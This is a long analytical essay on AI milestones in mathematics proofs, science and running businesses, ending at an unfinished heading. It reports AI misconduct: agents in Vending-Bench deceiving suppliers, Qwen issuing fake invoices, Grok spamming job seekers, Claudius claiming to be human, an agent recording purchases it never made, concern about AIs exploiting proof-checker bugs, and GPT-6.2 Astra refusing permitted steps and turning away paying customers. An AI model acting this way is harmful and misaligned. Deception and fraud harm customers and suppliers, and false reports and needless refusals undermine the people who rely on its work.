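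Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ combinations. His rough measure is 2ᵏ plus the time the expert needs to finish the proof. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try increasingly complex number systems. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short.

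He had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was greatly relieved the next morning to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, but a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

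### From counterexamples to proofs

The next two results were also constructions. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn a point's coordinates into new ones by addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it. This map multiplies areas near every point by the same factor, 1. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's factor is constant and not zero, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also settles every higher dimension. To check a counterexample, one works out the factor and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao noted in a July blog post that this takes very little time, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find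 the map.

The September Navier–Stokes proof, which led to the credit dispute, shows that a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Both camps wrote their proofs in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September Buckmaster had held back one of his and Alpöge's results because Lean had not finished verifying it.

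The results that followed were proofs of general statements, the kind that Gowers had found more worrying. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus on average over a stretch of time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

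On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The statement is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science. It compares how hard it is to calculate two quantities from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

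### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. Earlier in 2026 Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with the corresponding statement for a family of related functions.

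He published no readable version. When he tried to get one from Claude, the text ran to over 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so he released only 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof is correct. They had checked four things:

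- The statement of the hypothesis is the one in the library, which experts had already vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the library's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
- Every logical step is valid, according to several independent proof checkers.

The proof is long, but one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two other checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he built one of them because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen any agent try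 this unless someone asked it to.

The Riemann proof is AI's greatest achievement in mathematics but far from its most autonomous. Alpöge's expertise played a major part. He guided Claude through repeated attempts, although he writes that he eventually could not keep up with it. OpenAI's models had worked with much less help in October, when the company released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine counts 377 and reports that almost all came from a simple prompt, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the number as 706.

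Nobody yet knows how original Alpöge's proof is. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Williams considers it too early to say whether the proof contains either, because it is so long and rough. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that it seemed to contain all the number theory of the last 50 years. That suggests the proof combines existing work on an enormous scale, and it may contain new concepts as well. Mathematicians were also still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI.

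### Physics and biology

The best-documented case in physics concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way, and had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero. In February 2026 OpenAI and physicists from several universities showed that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles' directions line up in a special way.

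Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) carefully describes who did what. The physicists chose the problem and the special arrangement, drawing on older work, and calculated the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions became unmanageably long as the number rose. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then proved it in about 12 hours. The team confirmed that the formula obeys two relations that any correct amplitude must satisfy, and has since extended the approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The calculation is solidly confirmed, but nobody has measured the effect in an experiment.

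In biology, AlphaFold's predictions have much stronger experimental support than any idea from an LLM. An experiment supports one of the AI co-scientist's five hypotheses, but the experiment came before the hypothesis and the system had a strong clue. The biologist José Penadés said that the other four also made sense, and that his team had begun to investigate one it had never considered. A positive result from that investigation would be better evidence of discovery, because the AI suggested the idea before the experiment.

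The immunologist Unutmaz's report about o1-pro is weaker still because it included no experiment. He had asked the model to look for ideas in unlikely places, including video games in which players fight until one is left. The resulting hypothesis was that current cancer therapies may exhaust immune cells by stimulating them too frequently. In medicine, even an idea that succeeds in the laboratory needs years of trials to show whether it benefits patients.

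### Has discovery sped up?

Famous successes don't show whether discovery as a whole is speeding up. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, looks for a change of pace in public records, whether or not anyone credited an AI with the discoveries. AI agents collected the data, so some mistakes probably remain. The sharpest change is in reports of software security flaws. The table covers cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. Its fourth column projects the 2026 figures to a full year.

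| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Projected rate against 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The raw counts overstate the importance of the change. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly reported flaws in all software rose by 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public. The credits mention AI for only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws, so either many finders don't disclose using it or something else explains part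 of the rise.

The evidence of acceleration in mathematics was weaker. The number of combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a better guide, because nobody can choose the problems afterwards to make AI look good. AI helped settle three problems from five such lists in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, and the other two came from Ben Green's list of 100 problems, which mathematicians had previously settled at a steady rate of just under two a year.

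That tally is now out of date. In August it included only one solved Millennium Prize problem out of seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis have since been solved, and both are also on the list of problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale published in 1998. These lists are too short to give a precise rate, but solving two Millennium problems in three months, after one in the previous 26 years, is hard to attribute to chance.

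Progress in optimisation had not clearly accelerated. The note follows seven long-running efforts to make something faster or more efficient, such as training a small language model, compressing a file or playing chess. AI systems had set records in two of them, without visibly changing the trend. The chess program Stockfish was still improving by about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. Humans had made every improvement to the best known limit on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied, and the last six together lowered the exponent by only 0.0024. The note treats the lack of acceleration as a puzzle, because researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple model had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

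### Why mathematics and software came first

An idea in mathematics or software security is cheap to check. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 works. If a program can check each idea for a cent, checking all 1,000 costs $10. If each needs a $10,000 laboratory experiment, checking them costs $10 million, most of it spent on ideas that fail. Cheap checking also helps developers train a model before the search, because a program can reward correct answers on huge numbers of problems. After the search, it helps convince people that a result is right. Specialists accepted the Riemann proof within about a day, although none of them had read it.

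Erdős's problems had other advantages. They mostly belong to branches of mathematics that suit LLMs, range from trivial to very hard, and have been in one place since Bloom put them on his website. A Google DeepMind team tried 353 problems that people had already translated into formal logic, and its agent solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. The problems were also easy for amateurs to try. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems sound easier than they were.

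Their first apparent triumph came on Christmas Day 2025. The proof was correct, but within a few hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. AI's record also varied between branches of mathematics. In May 2026, Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field that connects other areas (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026).

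Easy checking cannot fully explain the gap, because results in optimisation are easy to check too. Anyone can time a program or play two chess engines against each other. Spending may explain part of the gap, since companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Secrecy may explain another part, because an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it. People have also competed over optimisation records for years and may have left few easy gains, whereas a system that keeps trying could still easily disprove an old conjecture that specialists believed and rarely tried to disprove.

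### Lost bets and revised tests

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt would be the judge. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. In February 2026 he announced that he expected to lose (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*).

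Litt changed his mind three months before the unit distance proof because, he said, he had misjudged existing models. In May he called that proof the first autonomous AI result that excited him for its own sake. It fits the terms of his bet better than the Riemann proof does, because Alpöge closely guided Claude on the Riemann proof. Litt still wonders whether an LLM could invent a concept as fruitful as the scheme, which reshaped algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, but he doubts that there is any part of mathematical research that AI could not do in principle.

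Wyeth, who had said that LLMs "have never done anything important", changed his mind for a different reason. In 2025 he suspected that much of their recent progress was an illusion, and expected this to show in METR's measurements before AI agents could handle eight-hour tasks. He bet on this and lost in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than he expected. He then wrote that he thought very advanced AI would more likely than not arrive soon.

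Discoveries had little to do with Wyeth's change of mind. A few months earlier, when he was already becoming less sceptical, he had written that LLMs had still produced no very convincing original insights. He also thought that outsiders could not judge LLMs' mathematical ability from publicity, at least until the models started solving seriously hard problems in one attempt. In May, Alon and colleagues said that the mathematics of the unit distance proof was produced in a single attempt. An observer who had waited for Wyeth's original test to be met would have changed their mind later than he did.

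In *A Bear Case*, from early 2025, Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not lead to AI "solving" mathematics, but admitted that if it did, his other predictions might fail too. He also predicted that reports of autonomous discoveries by AI would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The unit distance proof contradicts this second prediction, since experts examined it closely and thought more of it afterwards. Whether AI has "solved" mathematics depends on what the word means, but even with repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled only five of the 68 Erdős conjectures in the test by Adamczewski and Bloom.

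He also predicted that training on problems with checkable answers would not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check, and this prediction has held up better. AI's thin record in biology is consistent with it, but slower experiments could also explain that record, because a good hypothesis from the summer of 2026 might not have a result yet.

TsviBT's condition was that mathematicians take many concepts from LLMs and build further theory on them. The work on sums and products that followed the unit distance proof is a small step in that direction, but it is only one case. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that "theory building is completely out of reach right now". The autumn proofs may contain some new theory, but nobody will know until people understand them.

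The former mathematician David Bessis had argued that a proof loses much of its value if a machine can check it but a human cannot follow it, because mathematicians want proofs for the insight they give. His objection became more pressing in the autumn, and a text of 17 million lines is the most extreme example so far. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps at once. If they do, the insight will come later than the proof, and they will deserve some of the credit for it.

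In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) considers what it would mean if an LLM's output answered both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann questions. He argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in such news, because the models draw on what the community has built. He wrote most of the essay in August and left it almost unchanged when the Navier–Stokes results arrived in September, since Buckmaster's generous credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa seemed to him to support his view. By late November, an LLM's output had answered the Riemann question as well.

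Few people had expected that so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams, who reports these reactions, thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also takes seriously the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability hardly extends beyond mathematics and programming.

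## A startup pitch and a profitable business

A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggles to plan a wedding would probably also struggle to run a shop. Shopkeepers make thousands of decisions about suppliers, prices and customers. Few are hard, but a shopkeeper who forgets last week's order or believes every customer's story will soon run out of money. Running a business therefore tests abilities that a proof does not, such as staying organised for months and dealing with people who want something for nothing.

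People who propose a startup as a test of AI may mean any of four achievements:

| Achievement | Who judges it | How it can still come to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An idea for a business | Anyone who reads the description | Nobody builds it |
| A pitch that convinces investors | People who have not yet seen results | Customers don't want the product |
| A product that sells | Customers spending their own money | Each sale costs more than it brings in |
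| A company that lasts | Everyone it has to pay, year after year | A competitor or a change of fashion ruins it |

Investors usually judge a pitch before there are many sales, so they go by how plausible the plan is and how convincingly the founders present it. LLMs can write plausible, convincing text even for a bad plan. Suppose that one plan in ten is sound, and that investors back 60% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. Their backing then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and it raises the chance that a plan is sound from 10% to 25%. If an AI's polished writing increases the share of unsound plans they back to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the chance rises only to 12%. The AI in this example raises more money, but its success is weaker evidence that it understands business.

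### The same ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well first impressions of research ideas hold up once people carry the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an LLM above ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea to carry out, on a topic the person had chosen within natural language processing. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

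| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the AI's early advantage disappeared. Scores given before the work in most cases predicted later scores poorly, and the AI ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to do somewhat worse than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well produce better ideas. But any model's ideas are hard to judge from a description, and investors reading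 a pitch face the same difficulty.

Si and colleagues did not let anyone change the central method in this experiment, because they wanted to test the original idea. Startup founders, however, often change their product when customers don't want it, so a startup that begins with a poor idea can still become a good company. A test that rates only ideas does not measure the ability to make those changes.

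### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposes testing whether an AI can make $1 million on an online retail platform "in a few months with just a $100,000 investment". The AI would get the $100,000 at the start, without pitching for it. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Humans could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

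He wrote that something like this could be as little as two years away, which would have been July 2025. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* had reported a similar forecast a month earlier. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still called it the next milestone to watch for. By then he had added that the AI must make the money legally.

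Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail this test and so would not count as intelligent, while a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass, given enough time. The time limit answers the objection about the script, since money growing 7% a year takes 34 years to multiply by ten. The objection about people is harder to answer. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* notes that many capable people would be bad at developing products or would choose not to try, and that people in other professions could just as well propose managing a lawsuit or a home renovation as the test.

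Suleyman largely avoids these objections because he does not claim to measure intelligence "as such". He wants to know whether an AI can have a large effect on the world. He calls this ability artificial capable intelligence and places it somewhere before AGI. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Language Log post, defended the test on the same grounds, saying that anything that could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million would quickly gain a lot of wealth and power. Reliability matters here because someone can also get that rich by luck.

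### How often a gambler would pass

Suppose an AI ignores the instruction to sell products and simply gambles with the $100,000. At fair odds, no sequence of bets changes the average amount it ends up with, which stays at $100,000. Let p be its chance of finishing with at least $1 million. If it can't go into debt, its other outcomes are worth at least zero, so

$100,000 ≥ p × $1,000,000

and p can be at most 1 in 10. One bold bet reaches this limit, by staking everything on a 10% chance of winning ten times the stake. Casinos offer worse than fair odds, which lowers the limit. Investments with an expected gain of 5% over the period would raise it only to 10.5%.

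If 100 AI agents each made the bold bet, about ten would pass, and at least one almost certainly would. A company that published only its best result could then report a millionaire agent. Three independent passes in a row would happen by luck only once in 1,000 tries. But every attempt has to count, because a gambler who makes ten attempts has a 7% chance of passing at least three times.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how far a pass should change someone's mind. Suppose a capable AI would pass half the time, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is capable rather than just gambling. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 5, which should raise the observer's estimate to 56%. Three passes out of three have a ratio of 125, which should raise it to 97%.

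An AI that follows Suleyman's instruction faithfully can still succeed by luck. Another commenter on Language Log mentioned fashion and gag gifts, where almost every product fails but a hit can make a huge amount of money. Three successes are also weaker evidence of ability if all three shops sold into the same craze. A record of the AI's decisions would show whether it noticed demand that others had missed or launched 50 novelty mugs and waited for one to sell well.

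### A year with a simulated vending machine

Repeating a $100,000 test is expensive, so researchers have mostly used simulations and smaller sums. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses, began with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the model treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived and failed to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed after about 18 simulated days, and then sent an emergency email about the fees it was still paying. The same model did well in its best run, so the problem was reliability.

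A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year, charges it $2 a day for the machine, and scores it on its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515. That is 31 times the starting money, well above the tenfold gain that Suleyman asks for, but it doesn't show that the model could do the same with $100,000, because a single machine can sell only so many drinks.

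According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Record scores have risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, AI would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate, although linear projections are unreliable over such a long period.

Some of the profit comes from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol made the most money, $14,428. A real supplier would stop delivering or sue, so a high balance in the simulation can overstate how well the same behaviour would work in a real market.

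The simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 had evidently come across *Vending-Bench*, a public paper, in training. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model recalled that each product had a set price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price) and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as parts of an exam. It was partly right, since the rules do include both. But it bargained weakly, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and ranked only 12th. This resembles the problem of leaked exams, although the leak doesn't seem to have helped here.

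*AutoVend* (2026) gives the agent several machines to supply from a shared warehouse, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five LLM agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. Nobody would call that program intelligent, but it shows, as share-trading systems do, that a narrow method can be enough to make money. AlphaFold showed that a narrow method can also be enough to win a Nobel Prize.

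### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved their test from simulation to a real shop, a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of Claude named Claudius ran the shop and lost money in the first phase. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses had become rare by the second phase. Newer models were one reason, but Anthropic also gives much of the credit to better tools and a rule that Claudius must research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the full price of a sale. It was also ready to sign a contract to sell onions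 in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

Project Vend is evidence that an AI can run a small shop at a profit under favorable conditions. The customers were colleagues of the people running the experiment, and a human had to make every purchase, deliver the goods and stack the shelves. Humans also had to get the agents out of bad deals. Less friendly customers did more damage. Wall Street Journal reporters who got their own machine talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

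Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, is more optimistic about vending machines. A year after the office machine launched, he said he didn't think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that a skilled human would make four times as much as the best AI in the simulation, unless skill matters much less when running an office fridge. Fortune's own trial went less well. About 25 journalists sent requests to an agent called Vendo, which rejected a forged letter of authorisation but lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

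In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes one of them, a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor tables. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it bought no bread. Within about a month the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The gloves and tomatoes are stronger evidence of poor management than the early loss, because most new cafés spend heavily before they open. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot what it had already ordered once the record no longer fitted into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at one time.

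An AI agent named Luna acts as chief executive of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and chooses its stock and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that somebody first had to remind Luna of the staff policy it had written. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026), and Luna generally struggles to act unless something prompts it. Five months after opening, the shop was still losing money, although its employees were content, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

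Luna and Mona make most of the decisions a human manager would make, but neither could lose its home or be sued. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. It also chose to open a shop and a café, so these trials do not test whether an AI can come up with a business idea.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

In the closest trial to Suleyman's so far, the AI also had to come up with the business idea. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs had three models start five companies each, with $1,000 per company. Each company got a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. Under the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), companies had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and they could not send unsolicited messages or sell a product that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 companies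 lost money, according to the company-by-company results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and it took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs says the model concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Over the 77 hours the pessimism was justified, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 companies. The ranking by profit is therefore weak evidence of which model is best at business. Suleyman's test avoids this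 fault because a model can't reach $1 million by doing nothing.

Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily. Nearly all its revenue came from energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed at short notice. Both are sensible ideas, since the customers are in a hurry and willing to pay. But the funeral company lost $503 on two sales, the largest loss of the 15 companies.

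Fable was weak at turning visitors into buyers. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, whereas Faisal gives a typical figure of about 4% for businesses run by humans. At 4%, and with the same average price, Fable's five companies would have taken about $940 more. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, that would have nearly covered their total loss of $1,013. This gives only weak support to Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, because the calculation leaves out the cost of running the models.

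That cost can exceed all other costs combined. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that computing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 the agents spent on everything else. None of the agents earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for work it had not done, part of $12,431 in fake invoices that Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and Meta's Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row.

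Starting with an established product did not help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over an iPhone app with 61 users. Its training had covered programming thoroughly, and it made several legitimate improvements to the code, but it spent most of the day looking unsuccessfully for a way to reach customers. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447.

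These trials were all very short, and the most important missing comparison is with human founders given the same money and the same few days. Many of those founders would lose money too. The fake invoices are stronger evidence of poor judgment than the losses are, because any competent adult knows that billing strangers for nothing is fraud.

### A billion dollars on demand

Some people set the bar much higher than $1 million. For example, they say current AI cannot write a business plan, found the company, and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Critics reply, much as Chen and colleagues did about scientific breakthroughs, that this definition of AGI would exclude nearly every human. An AI that could build such a company whenever asked would be better at business than any human has ever been, and superintelligence would be a more accurate term.

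Defenders of the example can answer that they never meant it as a definition. They use it to show people who are impressed by exam scores how much current systems still can't do, and it works well for that purpose. But it mixes two shortcomings. An AI might fail because it lacks a rare talent that most people also lack, or because it can't keep a long project going without somebody stepping in. Only the second counts against its general intelligence, since ordinary people manage long projects all the time.

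A single billion-dollar company would also be weaker evidence of general AI than it seems, because developers can copy an AI cheaply, and a few of a million copies might succeed by luck.

A fairer test of general intelligence would be whether a small shop, with an AI making the decisions and strangers as customers, can cover its costs for a year, because many people of ordinary ability could pass it. Failures at this level are also easier to learn from. If Hanna Petersson is right that Mona's strange orders came from forgetting, better records might prevent them, much as checklists helped Claudius. Forgetting is less likely to explain the failures of the 15 companies of November, since none had more than four sales to track. Their agents had trouble judging what strangers would buy and how much to spend on reaching them, and it is not yet clear whether better tools would fix this.

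## Economic transformation as a measure of AI

Around the start of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's five small companies took $698 from customers, while OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, as the Wall Street Journal reported. Only the $698 is an AI's own achievement in business, because an AI chose what the five companies would sell and made the products. OpenAI sells an AI, but people designed it, set its price and found its customers. Spreadsheet programs have also earned billions of dollars without being able to run a business.

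The distinction is becoming harder to draw, because AI now does much of the work on AI products. In the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), the co-founder said Claude was writing about 95% of the code in Anthropic's software engineering. Mann also mentioned customer service software that resolved 82% of queries without a human. A company that pays for such software is buying labour, much as it does when it pays wages. AI revenue is therefore good evidence that AI does work people value, but weak evidence that an AI could run the business that sells the work.

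### Definitions based on paid work

If people buy enough of this labour, the whole economy should change, and some definitions of AGI rely on that. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the comparison could be with the best human at each task, an average one, or one picked at random. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the pay they receive. The definition does not exclude physical work, so it is unclear whether an AI that did every office job but could not fix a pipe would qualify.

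Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" and measures it with an "economic Turing test", which he says he did not invent. An employer contracts an agent to do a job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that job. Mann extends the test to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. AI becomes transformative when it passes the test for 50% of the basket, weighted by pay, though he says the exact threshold matters little.

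Weighting by money can make a narrow AI look broad. Suppose an economy consists of 70 shop assistants who each earn $30,000 and 30 programmers who each earn $100,000. The programmers are 30% of the workers but receive $3 million of the $5.1 million in pay, or 59%. An AI that employers would hire only as a programmer would meet Mann's threshold. In a real economy no single occupation receives half of all pay, so an AI would need to pass in many occupations. The test works only for jobs that people can do remotely, because employers would recognize a robot doing in-person work, such as plumbing, as a machine.

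Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*. He said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." For developed countries, he suggested 5% after inflation. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, compared with 14 years at 5% and just over seven at 10%.

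Nadella wanted growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, but the Industrial Revolution itself would have fallen well short of his standard. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AGI is not a milestone* that growth in that period averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted.

### The $100 billion clause

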